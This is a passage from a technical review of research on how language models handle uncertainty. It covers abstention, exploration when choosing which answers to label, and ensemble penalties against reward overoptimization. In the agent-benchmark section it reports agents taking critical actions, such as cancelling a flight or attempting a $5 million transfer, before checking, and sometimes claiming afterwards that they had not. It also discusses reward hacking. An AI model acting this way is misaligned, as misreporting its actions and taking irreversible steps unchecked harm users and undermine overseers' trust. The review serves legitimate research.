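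The main problem may be failing to act on uncertainty rather than failing to measure it. The reasoning text often expressed doubt before the model gave a definite answer, sometimes with invented values for the missing details. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline. A better epistemic estimate would not help a model that already signals doubt but answers anyway. A system prompt describing when to decline improved abstention in both kinds of model without causing many more unnecessary refusals.

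These models date from 2025 or earlier. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels only 88% of the time on a sample.

### Agents that act before checking

An AI agent uses tools to take actions such as booking travel or sending money, so an action it should have declined can do lasting damage. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair, and either decline the other or ask for clarification about it. The two tasks differ by a single change to the instructions, the tools or the environment. For example, a file may be labelled in its own data as the 2024 version while the official registry lists the 2025 version as current.

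Each pair has one task the model should do and one it should decline, and the model passes only if it handles both correctly. A model that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act scores at most 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models with 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. The models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but declined only 59.1% of the tasks they should have declined.

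Whether a model completed one task of a pair was almost unrelated to whether it declined the other, with an average within-model correlation of −0.10. Models passed 67% of pairs in which the agent lacked a necessary tool, but only 28% of those with conflicting evidence.

Under the threshold rule, an agent should be more cautious when mistakes are harder to undo, because $k$ is larger. The models were barely more cautious in such cases. On tasks they should have declined, they refused 63.0% of the time when the task involved changing something and 62.0% of the time when it required only a report.

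The order of actions also matters. In one task, the instructions for rebooking a flight contradicted each other, and seven models cancelled the existing flight before pointing this out, though checking first would have taken very little effort. In 2.6% of the runs in which an agent should have declined, it took a critical action and then claimed that it hadn't. Three models tried to transfer $5 million in the simulation and failed only because the balance was too low.

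More information would not have prevented most failures of this kind. When the problem appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had already received tool output showing the problem. Liu and colleagues ran each task only once per model, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between acting and declining appeared in 16 of the 17 models.

### Evidence that contains no information

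The fabricated-evidence experiments tested whether agents decline when no search could help. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) asked 12 models questions such as whether a stock would close higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin toss. Each model could give a probability, search the web or decline by saying that the outcome was unpredictable. The prompt stated that the search tool could not return information about the future.

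In the first experiment, with 40 cases, models gave a prediction 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question. This rose to 14.8% when the prompt included two prices and 54.0% when it included a full panel of market indicators. A second experiment tested whether the panel's content mattered. In its baseline, which Aggarwal describes in some places as no panel and in others as a short one, models gave a prediction 24.5% of the time. This rose to 37.6% with a full panel of real data and 36.8% with a full panel in which every number was false for that date. The false numbers came from the same asset on other dates, so they didn't look wrong.

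The averages combine very different results from individual models. Three Claude models accounted for most of the effect, going from 1.4% to 40.3% with either kind of full panel. Four models never made a prediction, although the software could not read most of the output from one of them. Three others nearly always made a prediction, whatever the display.

Making a prediction was often a milder error than it sounds, because any stated probability counted, even one near 50%, which is not a confident forecast. If only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% count, the prediction rate in the first experiment falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. But the stated probabilities did slightly worse than always saying 50%, with a Brier score of 0.281 compared with 0.250.

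When models were told to classify whether the question was knowable before acting, predictions with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. A placebo instruction of similar length, which told them to be thorough, reduced predictions only to 47.6%. This directly supports paying attention to the source of uncertainty. The models could therefore recognize that the outcome was unpredictable, but they usually didn't act on this unless the prompt made them consider it first. The classification didn't measurably worsen performance on answerable questions.

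Aggarwal also trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins and similar objects. After training, the model made no predictions on the original 40 cases. The training failed when the response format left no room for reasoning. In the tests on new subjects, every unpredictable question contained the word "will" and no answerable one did, so a model could have passed by declining every question about the future. On a separate set built to rule out that shortcut, the trained model still declined few of the answerable questions.

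### Three ways to control abstention

The simplest remedy is to tell the model what each outcome is worth. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li et al., 2026) uses a prompt that tells a model to state its confidence and follow some principles about honesty, and that offers 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining. If $p$ is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering is worthwhile only when $p-(1-p)>0.4$, or $p>0.7$. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, this prompt reduced the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong from 53% to 36%, while the share of questions it answered fell from about 97% to 56%. A model that estimated $p$ accurately and followed the payoffs would have been wrong on less than 30% of the questions it answered.

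Averaged over three models, the prompt separated right from wrong answers better than a simple cutoff on stated confidence. But for GPT-5 mini the cutoff did slightly better, with 32% of answers wrong when the model answered as many questions as it did with the prompt. Such prompts work on any model and need no retraining.

A prompt cannot promise a particular error rate. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, choose a cutoff that comes with a statistical guarantee. They run the model on test questions with known answers and record an uncertainty score for each response. For every candidate cutoff, they count the $n$ responses it would let through and calculate an upper bound on their true error rate:

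$$\frac{\text{wrong responses}}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of candidate cutoffs and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The method chooses the most permissive cutoff whose bound is below the developer's limit. With 20 candidates and $\delta$ = 0.05, 100 errors in 2,000 responses give a bound of 8.9%, which meets a 10% limit. With 10 errors in 200 responses, the observed error rate is the same 5%, but the bound is 17.2% and the cutoff fails. If every cutoff fails, the method returns none. (Dong and Shinnou also offer an exact bound that is usually less strict.)

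The guarantee works with any uncertainty score, so it doesn't require separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. A poor score only means the system answers fewer questions. But future questions must resemble the test questions, and the limit applies only to the average error rate, so a system could meet a 10% limit and still be wrong half the time on one topic, such as medieval bishops.

The third approach, abstention training, uses examples or rewards to teach a model when to decline, but the trained model usually has a fixed answer rate. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this with training a model only to answer correctly and then using a probe to withhold doubtful answers. They tested three models on three sets of factual questions. With the same share of questions answered, the probe method's average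 error rate was 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than those of three kinds of abstention training. The smallest gain was over TruthRL, which the probe method beat in only 17 of 27 comparisons.

Abstention training sometimes does better than applying a cutoff to the original model. In a comparison of semantic entropy with TruthRL, the trained model's advantage came from answering more questions correctly. It was no better at choosing which to decline. Of the answers that semantic entropy would have withheld, 84.6% were wrong, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL. Since semantic entropy measures total uncertainty, this is good evidence that total uncertainty is enough for deciding when to abstain if each question has one right answer.

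Keeping the decision to answer or decline outside the model lets a developer use a cutoff of 0.5 for a quiz and 0.9 for medical advice without retraining the model. TruthRL's answer rate hardly changed even when Zhang and colleagues retrained it with different rewards for declining. The developer still has to retrain the probe after training the model for accuracy, and accuracy training often weakens the model's own signals of confidence.

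### The cost of refusing too often

A model can reduce its errors just by declining to answer almost every question. When Zong and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if they were uncertain, Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2% of the questions. GPT-5 mini answered 29% and withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first makes far fewer errors. But if a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses three, the first averages only 0.048 points per question, while the second averages 0.48. The first model scores higher only if a wrong answer loses more than about 8.4 points.

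Tests made up entirely of questions a model should decline cannot detect this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) uses 3,000 questions that models were unlikely to be able to answer, such as questions about invented people or about events after their training. Fourteen models scored from 0.31 to 0.81 overall, although nearly all of them could find facts in a document that contained them. Two of the three parts of this score measure restraint. A program that always printed "I don't know" would get full marks on both, but would score zero on the paired tasks of Liu and colleagues.

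## Exploring where knowledge is missing

A system that explores chooses some of its actions or queries to learn what it doesn't know, whereas declining a question leaves it no better informed. Developers want exploration when they train a reward model and must choose which pairs of answers people should compare. They also want it when a language model works as an agent and must choose which experiment to run or which option to try next.

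Collecting 100,000 human comparisons at five minutes each would take about four years of full-time work (Gleave and Irving, 2022, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*). Many of these comparisons barely improve the reward model, because it could already predict the rater's choice or because no amount of data would make the choice predictable.

### Two pairs that split the raters

Suppose a developer has an ensemble of reward models and two pairs of answers that raters could compare. The first pair is two good names for a cat, and the choice between them is a matter of taste. The second pair is two explanations of an obscure tax rule. Most raters would prefer the same explanation, but the ensemble was trained on hardly any comparisons about tax. The table gives the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first answer in each pair, and what follows from it.

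| | Cat names | Tax explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the members | 0.5 in all | 0.1 in half, 0.9 in half |
| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total uncertainty | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Aleatoric part | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Epistemic part | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Variance between members | 0 | 0.16 |
| Average prediction after one rater prefers the first answer | 0.5 | 0.82 |

Only the comparison between the tax explanations is worth showing to a rater. If the rater prefers the first explanation, the combined weight of the members that predicted 0.9 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the weight of those that predicted 0.1 falls to 0.1. The new average prediction is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A rater's choice between the cat names would leave the weights and the average unchanged, because every member gave that choice the same probability.

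For an explorer that seeks total uncertainty, the tax explanations and the cat names are tied at first, at 1 bit each. Once it has asked about the tax explanations, their total uncertainty falls to 0.68 bits, so it asks about the cat names next. Their uncertainty is noise, which answers don't reduce, so they stay at 1 bit and the explorer keeps asking about them until the money runs out.

Ranking pairs by total uncertainty gives a different order from ranking them by epistemic uncertainty only if some choices are noisier than others. If every pair had an aleatoric part of 0.47 bits, the two orders would be the same. Gleave and Irving think many datasets are close to this case. Human preferences are not, because people agree almost completely about some pairs and split evenly over others.

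An ensemble can also fail to identify a pair worth labeling. If none of its members has learned anything about tax, they may all predict 0.5 for the tax explanations, making that pair look the same as the cat names. Fixed random networks like those in epistemic neural networks are meant to make such agreement unlikely, but they do not help when every member has learned the same wrong preference from labels on familiar topics.

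### Choosing the next question

*Thompson sampling* draws one plausible model at random, acts as if it were true, and uses the result to update the weights of all the models. Suppose an agent can pass each task to one of two helpers. The first has succeeded on 60 of 100 tasks and the second on 1 of 2. The agent draws a plausible success rate for each helper and gives the next task to whichever has the higher draw. If every rate was equally plausible at the start, the second helper gets the next task about 36% of the time, because a record of 1 in 2 fits almost any rate. An agent that always chose the helper with the better record would never use the second helper again, even if its true success rate was 90%.

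If the second helper had succeeded on 50 of 100 tasks instead, it would win only about 8% of the draws. Its chance of succeeding on the next task is 50% with either record, so the total uncertainty about that task is 1 bit in both cases. The agent explores less with the longer record because it has less left to learn about the helper.

*Double Thompson sampling* chooses a pair of answers by drawing one plausible reward model and taking the answer it scores highest, then drawing more models until one scores a different answer highest. A simpler rule is to compute the variance of the members' predictions for every pair and ask about the pair with the largest variance. Of the two pairs in the table, this rule would pick the tax explanations, which have a variance of 0.16, while the other pair has a variance of 0.

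The largest-variance rule and double Thompson sampling can disagree. Suppose a model has written two good answers, A and B, and two poor ones, C and D. Half the ensemble members predict a 0.35 probability that A is better than B, and half predict 0.65, so the variance is 0.0225. For C against D, half predict 0.1 and half 0.9, so the variance is 0.16. The largest-variance rule selects C and D for comparison. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B, because no member ranks C or D first. If users will only ever see the best answer, the order of the two poor ones has no direct use, but comparing them might still improve the reward model's predictions on other questions.

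### Two early experiments

Gleave and Irving tested these ideas on human comparisons of summaries. They built an ensemble by fine-tuning a pretrained 417-million-parameter language model several times. Each member had its own random final layer and trained on its own random half of the data. At each step, the system drew 16 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000 and chose one for which it would receive the human label, up to 4,096 labels in all.

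In one comparison, none of three rules for choosing pairs did significantly better than choosing at random. The three rules were choosing the pair with the most even predicted split, Thompson sampling, and choosing the pair with the largest variance.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the noise problem explains the failure of the second rule, which seeks total uncertainty. It cannot explain why the largest-variance rule failed, so they checked the ensemble's estimates directly. They trained a reward model on all the human labels, treated its predictions as the truth, and trained new ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions, so that they could compare each ensemble's disagreement with its actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 for ensembles of three and reached at most 0.36, with an ensemble of 42. These low correlations show that the ensembles estimated epistemic uncertainty poorly,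 even though their average predictions were well calibrated and so gave a good estimate of total uncertainty.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. The test may also have made it hard for any selection rule to do well, because the system could only choose among existing comparisons, and most of these may have been about equally informative.

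*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reports a much better result with a different set-up. For each prompt, a small language model, Gemini Nano, wrote 100 candidate answers, and the exploration rule picked two to compare. The ensemble was ten small networks that took Gemini Nano's activations as input. Training pulled each network towards its own random starting weights, which kept them from becoming alike.

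The raters were simulated. A reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro scored each answer, and a random draw based on the two scores decided which answer won. Two draws for the same pair agreed only about 62% of the time on average, the same rate as for a pair that splits raters 74 to 26. An exploration method that mistook this randomness for missing knowledge could therefore waste many queries on it.

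The researchers measured progress by having the learned reward model pick the best of 100 answers and checking how often the simulated raters preferred that answer to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. Randomly chosen pairs took 30,000 comparisons to reach a level that double Thompson sampling reached with only about a tenth as many. The largest-variance rule did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept selecting informative pairs even when the information did not help to find good answers, as with C and D.

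They also tried many rules that use a single reward model with no estimate of uncertainty. The best of these favoured answers with high predicted scores, and it did much worse than double Thompson sampling. In one example, the simulated raters preferred one answer to another 57.5% of the time, but both methods predicted the opposite at some point. The ensemble's range of plausible predictions still included the right preference, and double Thompson sampling corrected its prediction with more data, while the single reward model never did.

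This is fairly good evidence for the epistemic part of the uncertainty. The single reward model and the ensemble predicted individual choices about equally well, so their estimates of total uncertainty were probably of similar quality. The ensemble was much better at predicting two choices jointly, which tests whether a model can distinguish ignorance from noise.

It is hard to say why this experiment succeeded where the earlier one failed. The later system could compare newly written answers, its ensemble was built to stay diverse, and its raters were simulated. The researchers also measured success by the quality of the best answers, whereas Gleave and Irving measured accuracy on all comparisons.

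### Matching 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000

The 2024 experiment trained only the reward model. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained both the reward model and the language model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. They used 200,000 prompts on topics such as writing, coding, mathematics and science, and kept another 1,000 for the final evaluation.

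The baseline was ordinary *offline* training, which collects all the comparisons before the language model starts to learn from them. Raters therefore see only the original model's answers, and the language model's answers become less like those as training improves it.

*Online* training updates both models after every 64 comparisons, so raters always see recent answers. Earlier versions of this method improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse with a small change to the training signal. When the language model has written answers $Y$ and $Y'$, the signal for $Y$ is

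$$p(Y \text{ beats } Y') - \tfrac12 + \epsilon$$

where $p$ is the reward model's prediction and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. A positive signal makes an answer more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. If $p$ is 0.7 and $\epsilon$ is 0, the better answer gets +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.05, they get +0.25 and −0.15, so training encourages good answers a little more strongly than it discourages bad ones.

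The full method adds an epistemic neural network to choose the comparisons. The researchers attached 100 pairs of small networks to the reward model, which gives 100 plausible reward models. Each pair has one fixed random network and one that learns. Together, the pairs increased the number of parameters by less than 5%.

For each prompt, the method then works as follows:

1. The current language model writes 16 candidate answers, which form 120 possible pairs.
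2. Each of the 100 plausible reward models predicts which answer would win in every pair.
3. The method selects the pair whose predictions have the largest variance and sends it to a rater.
4. The rater's choice updates the main reward model and, separately, each of the 100 learning networks.

The uncertainty estimate affects only which comparisons the raters make. The language model still trains on the main reward model's predictions, with no penalty for uncertain ones.

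One prompt asked whether a remark about the water in lettuce and cucumbers was positive or negative. Of the 16 answers, the pair with the smallest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the largest was "positive" and "Neutral." A rater's choice in the first pair would be close to random, while a choice in the second shows which reading is right. The variances differed in this way before the networks were trained on any labels. Two answers that mean the same thing probably produce similar activations, so each random network gives them similar scores.

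With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the full method matched what offline training achieved with 200,000. Only part of this more than tenfold reduction in comparisons comes from the uncertainty estimate. Online training with randomly chosen pairs already did much better than offline training, and choosing pairs by uncertainty brought a further large improvement. Asghari and colleagues plot the win rates but do not quantify how much each change contributed.

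The experiment also does not compare epistemic with total uncertainty. It tested the largest-variance rule against choosing pairs at random, and no method chose the pair with the most even predicted split, as a rule based on total uncertainty would. The experiment therefore shows that an epistemic estimate is useful for choosing comparisons, but not that total uncertainty would have failed.

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices again simulated the raters. The same simulator judged the final answers, so the win rates measure how well each method learned the simulator's preferences. Real raters can be wrong in ways that the simulator may not reproduce. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project with 60,000 comparisons in which the model learned to copy the opening sentences of each article, apparently because hurried raters preferred copied text. If raters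 consistently prefer the wrong answer, better exploration will only make the reward model learn that preference sooner.

The paper's most striking figure is a gain of 1,000 times: one million comparisons with the new method would match one billion with offline training. This is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's win rate $w$ after $n$ comparisons,

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

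with $a$ and $b$ chosen to match the data. On such a curve, every tenfold increase in comparisons shrinks the distance to a perfect win rate by the same factor. The offline curve has to hold up to a billion comparisons, which is 5,000 times as many as the training prompts could supply.

### Agents that stay close to what they have tried

In these experiments, an algorithm outside the language model decided what to ask, but a language model working as an agent has to decide this itself. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang et al., 2026) tested five models on this task (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7), using seven datasets on topics such as proteins, chemical reactions and catalysts. In one, the model had to find good conditions for a reaction among 1,728 combinations of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature.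 It could run 50 experiments in ten batches of five, and after each batch it received the results from a table of past measurements.

The models' reasoning mentioned exploration in 92% of cases, and their choices usually included something they had proposed to explore. But the experiments they chose were not the informative ones. To measure this, Akke and colleagues used a statistical model that predicts the result of every combination, $\mu$, along with its uncertainty, $\sigma$. They then fitted a formula to the language models' choices:

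$$P(\text{choose } x) \propto \exp\big(V\mu(x) + U\sigma(x)\big)$$

A positive $U$ means that the agent prefers uncertain combinations. For the five models with reasoning turned on and the real chemical names in the prompt, $U$ was about −3. When two combinations had the same predicted result, these models were about 20 times less likely to choose the one that was a standard deviation more uncertain. They avoided uncertainty more than any standard method that makes such predictions, including one that always picks the highest predicted result.

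Akke and colleagues trace this to the list of past results in the prompt. The models kept proposing combinations close to those on the list. A model's reasoning can count a batch as exploration because it includes an untried solvent, even if the batch changes only one ingredient of a recipe already tested. Models with reasoning turned on stayed even closer to the list than those without it.

The researchers tried three remedies:

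- *An instruction.* One sentence told the models to consider every candidate and how much it would reduce uncertainty. Their choices hardly changed.
- *An uncertainty estimate.* A tool gave the models access to the statistical model's predictions and uncertainties. This took their choices roughly half of the way towards those of standard methods that seek uncertainty.
- *No history.* The models could use the tool but no longer saw the list of past results. Their preference for uncertain combinations then rose to about the level of Thompson sampling.

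In the third case, the researchers removed the list and also switched off some of the tool's filters. A follow-up with two of the models suggests that removing the list made the difference.

The tool did not reliably improve the results, and the effect of removing the history was too small to distinguish from zero. One possible reason is that staying near the best recipe so far is often a reasonable strategy in a campaign of 50 experiments. The language models beat the best statistical method on two of the seven datasets, but across all seven, no configuration clearly beat the average statistical method. The study is therefore stronger evidence about how these agents choose than about how much those choices hurt their results.

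In one dataset, the best ligand for the reaction was CgMe-PPh, an obscure compound with 13 results on Google Scholar, compared with 2,600 for a popular alternative. When the prompt replaced all the chemical names with meaningless labels, GPT-5.4 used the best ligand in 48.5% of its choices. With the real names, this fell to 5.6%. GPT-5.4 described the ligand in its reasoning as "unknown, high risk" and usually avoided it for that reason, even though it often also described the ligand as a possible high-value target for exploration.

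### Settling too early on one helper

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a much simpler decision. A language model had to pass each of 50 arithmetic questions in turn to one of two helpers. One helper was right 60% of the time and the other 50%, but the model was given only their records so far. The prompt included a reminder that a helper with very few attempts might be underexplored.

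GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B tended to settle on one of two helpers within the first few rounds and use it almost every time after that, whereas a good explorer would try both and gradually favour the better one. In many of the 30 runs, the model settled on the worse helper. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models.

Choi and colleagues compared the models with a standard rule, *upper confidence bound*, which gives each helper $i$ the score

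$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}}$$

Here $\hat\mu_i$ is the helper's success rate so far, $n_i$ is the number of questions it has received, and $t$ is the number of rounds. The helper with the higher score gets the next question. For records of 60 in 100 and 1 in 2, the scores are about 0.8 and 2.0, so the agent tries the second helper again. The added term depends on how often the agent has tried a helper, not on how unpredictable the helper's answers are, so after enough trials it becomes small even for a helper that is right exactly half the time.

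In a further test with Qwen2.5-7B, one helper was right 60% of the time and the other 40%. The table shows how often the model still chose the worse helper in most of the last ten rounds.

| What the model received | Runs that ended on the worse helper |
|---|---|
| The helpers' records | 50.0% |
| The records and the formula | 23.3% |
| The records and the calculated scores | 0% |

The model could not calculate the scores reliably, but it followed them once it had them. Supplying the scores was enough to solve the problem when there were two options and the model could see a score for each. The chemistry agents chose among hundreds or thousands of combinations, and supplying an estimate only partly solved the problem for them.

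The problem also appeared in a more realistic test in which four different models could consult one another on hard science questions. GPT-5 consulted the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. In another test, ten agents each held different documents, and the useful documents moved from agent to agent at random. In this test, models told to balance exploration with using what they knew did worse than models that consulted a random agent.

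### Exploring without an estimate of uncertainty

Some language models explore well when exploring is their only task. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put agents in three text-based worlds: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. The agents' only goal was to find out as much as they could in 100 steps. The researchers measured what share of each world's places, objects and possible actions an agent discovered. They then gave the agent's notes to another model, Qwen3-4B, and measured how much the notes changed that model's success rate on ordinary tasks.

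| Explorer | Share discovered | Change in success rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |

Claude Opus 4.5 found nearly everything, so at least some language-model agents can explore. The small models' notes were worse than no notes, probably because they were incomplete or repetitive. Training Qwen3-4B to complete tasks made it worse at exploring, because the training did not reward exploration.

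Ye and colleagues alternated ordinary task training with training that rewarded discovery. Qwen3-4B trained this way had a success rate of 77.2%, compared with 73.9% after task training alone. Letting it explore before each task raised its success rate to 79.5%, whereas the model trained only on tasks did slightly worse when it explored first.

This method does not estimate uncertainty. It rewards breadth, which an agent can achieve by opening every drawer in turn. That works when the world is small enough to search and a drawer's contents stay the same until someone moves them, because there is little noise to get stuck on. It would not work for the chemistry datasets, where an agent with 50 experiments can test only 3% of 1,728 recipes and has to choose the ones it would learn most from.

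### Thompson sampling in words

Another proposal is to have language models carry out the steps of a proven exploration method. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, do this for Thompson sampling by giving a language model three separate jobs:

1. Keep a written summary of what the agent knows about its situation and what it is still unsure of.
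2. Read the summary and write down one hypothesis that fits it.
3. Act as if that hypothesis were true.

After each attempt, the model in the first role revises the summary, and the cycle repeats. In the word game Wordle, for example, the summary records which letters the clues have confirmed or ruled out. The hypothesis is a possible target word, and the agent acts on it by guessing that word.

With GPT-4o in all three roles, this agent did better than three other agent designs at Wordle and at guessing the code of a three-digit lock, although none of its prompts told it to explore. Both games have reliable clues and one fixed answer, so all the uncertainty is epistemic, and the games cannot test whether the method avoids noise.

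A more relevant test used random rewards. The agent had 100 turns to choose among five options, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. Its total loss was slightly lower than ordinary Thompson sampling's, but only when the researchers raised the *temperature* of the second job, a setting that makes sampled text more varied. At lower temperatures, the model kept writing hypotheses in which the option with the most successes so far was the best. These hypotheses varied much less than they should have given the evidence, and the agent explored too little. The range of hypotheses therefore depended partly on a setting unrelated to what the agent knows, much as an ensemble's disagreement can depend on the scale of its starting weights.

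The method also struggled when actions had random effects. In a small simulated river where the current sometimes pushes the swimmer back, it failed with GPT-4o but matched ordinary Thompson sampling with o1-mini, a stronger model. In a longer river, it had trouble with o1-mini too, because the model planned poorly under this randomness. Both models are old now, and Arumugam and Griffiths expect the method to work better with better models.

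Stronger models may not remove a different problem. In a test where the agent had to solve a customer's technical fault within 20 turns, GPT-4o began by listing possible causes and giving each a probability. Sometimes the list left out the true cause, so the agent could never draw it as a hypothesis. Even so, none of the other designs did significantly better. When the researchers made sure the list included the true cause, without marking it as correct, the agent did far better than the others.

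## Penalising rewards the model is unsure of

An answer that gets different scores from the reward models in an ensemble is worth showing to raters while they are still available. Once the raters have finished their comparisons and a language model is training on the scores, such an answer is risky, because nobody will correct its score if it is too high.

Training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, including some that it scores too highly. *Reward overoptimization*, a form of reward hacking, happens when the scores keep rising while the answers get worse.

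### How training finds overrated answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*, in which a language model writes $n$ answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself, usually with a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $\lambda$ is the strength of this penalty, the ideal result of training gives an answer $y$ the probability

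$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is its original probability and $r(y)$ is its score. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use this formula to show that errors in the score act exponentially. Overrating an answer by 1 point multiplies its weight by 7.4 when $\lambda$ is 0.5, and by about 22,000 when $\lambda$ is 0.1.

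Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized a language model against those smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the large model's score followed the curve $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the divergence from the original model and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance.

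The same decline occurs when researchers can check the answers exactly. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a reward model choose among a small Llama model's answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates per problem. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose nine in ten of a language model's answers are of familiar kinds, with a true quality of 0, and the reward model's typical error on them is 0.1. The tenth is unusual, with a true quality of −1 and a typical error of 1. If the errors are normally distributed, best-of-n sampling gives these averages:

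| Candidates | Chance that the winner is unusual | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 10 | 12% | 0.21 | −0.12 |
| 100 | 66% | 0.64 | −0.66 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 1.51 | −1.00 |

The unusual answers are chosen because their scores vary more, so with enough candidates one will get a very high score by mistake. In the experiments, quality rose at first, probably because familiar answers also differ in quality and the reward model ranks them fairly well.

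An estimate of the reward model's epistemic uncertainty would help here. In the simplest case that Gao and colleagues consider, a score is the true quality plus independent noise. If true quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2.97 when the noise variance is 0.01, but only 1.5 when it is 1. A forced choice still depends only on the average prediction, as in the umbrella example. But the right average for an unfamiliar answer depends on how large the errors are for answers of that kind, which a single score does not show.

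Noise of one fixed size would slow the improvement without reversing it, so Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must contribute to the decline. Larger errors on unusual answers, like those in the table, are one possible cause.

### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

According to *RewardUQ* (2026), researchers mostly estimate a reward model's uncertainty with an ensemble, using the variance of the members' scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores: their mean, their minimum, and their mean minus a multiple $c$ of their variance,

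$$\bar r - c\cdot\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

Suppose five reward models give an unusual answer scores of 4, 3, 3, 3 and −1, while all five give an ordinary answer a 2. The unusual answer's scores have a mean of 2.4 and a variance of 15.2/5, or 3.04.

| Rule | Unusual answer | Ordinary answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.4 | 2 | Unusual |
| Minimum | −1 | 2 | Ordinary |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.88 | 2 | Ordinary |

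The mean does not reflect how much the ensemble members disagree, so comparing it with the other two rules on the same ensemble tests whether the epistemic estimate helps beyond averaging.

Penalising disagreement between the members of an ensemble is better than penalising total uncertainty, which would push the language model away from matters of taste, such as the choice between two good names for a cat. If every member gives both names the same score, the members agree and there is no penalty.

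The members' scores must also be on the same scale. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding 10 to all of one member's scores would not change its predictions but would make the minimum and the variance meaningless. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by adding a term to the training loss that keeps the scores near zero.

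Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. Imagine an opponent who can shift weight towards the members with the lowest scores, but pays $\beta$ times the divergence from equal weights. The lowest total the opponent can reach is

$$-\beta\ln\Big(\frac1k\sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big)$$

For the unusual answer, this is 2.24 when $\beta$ is 10, 0.55 when it is 1 and −0.84 when it is 0.1, so the result moves from nearly the mean to nearly the minimum as $\beta$ shrinks. The variance penalty approximates the formula with $c = 1/(2\beta)$, and gives 2.25, 0.88 and −12.8 for the same values. The lowest score from any member is −1, so a strong variance penalty can lower the reward far more than the ensemble justifies. With only five members, the estimated variance also has a typical error of about 71%, which makes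 the penalty on any single answer very rough.

### Early results with ensembles

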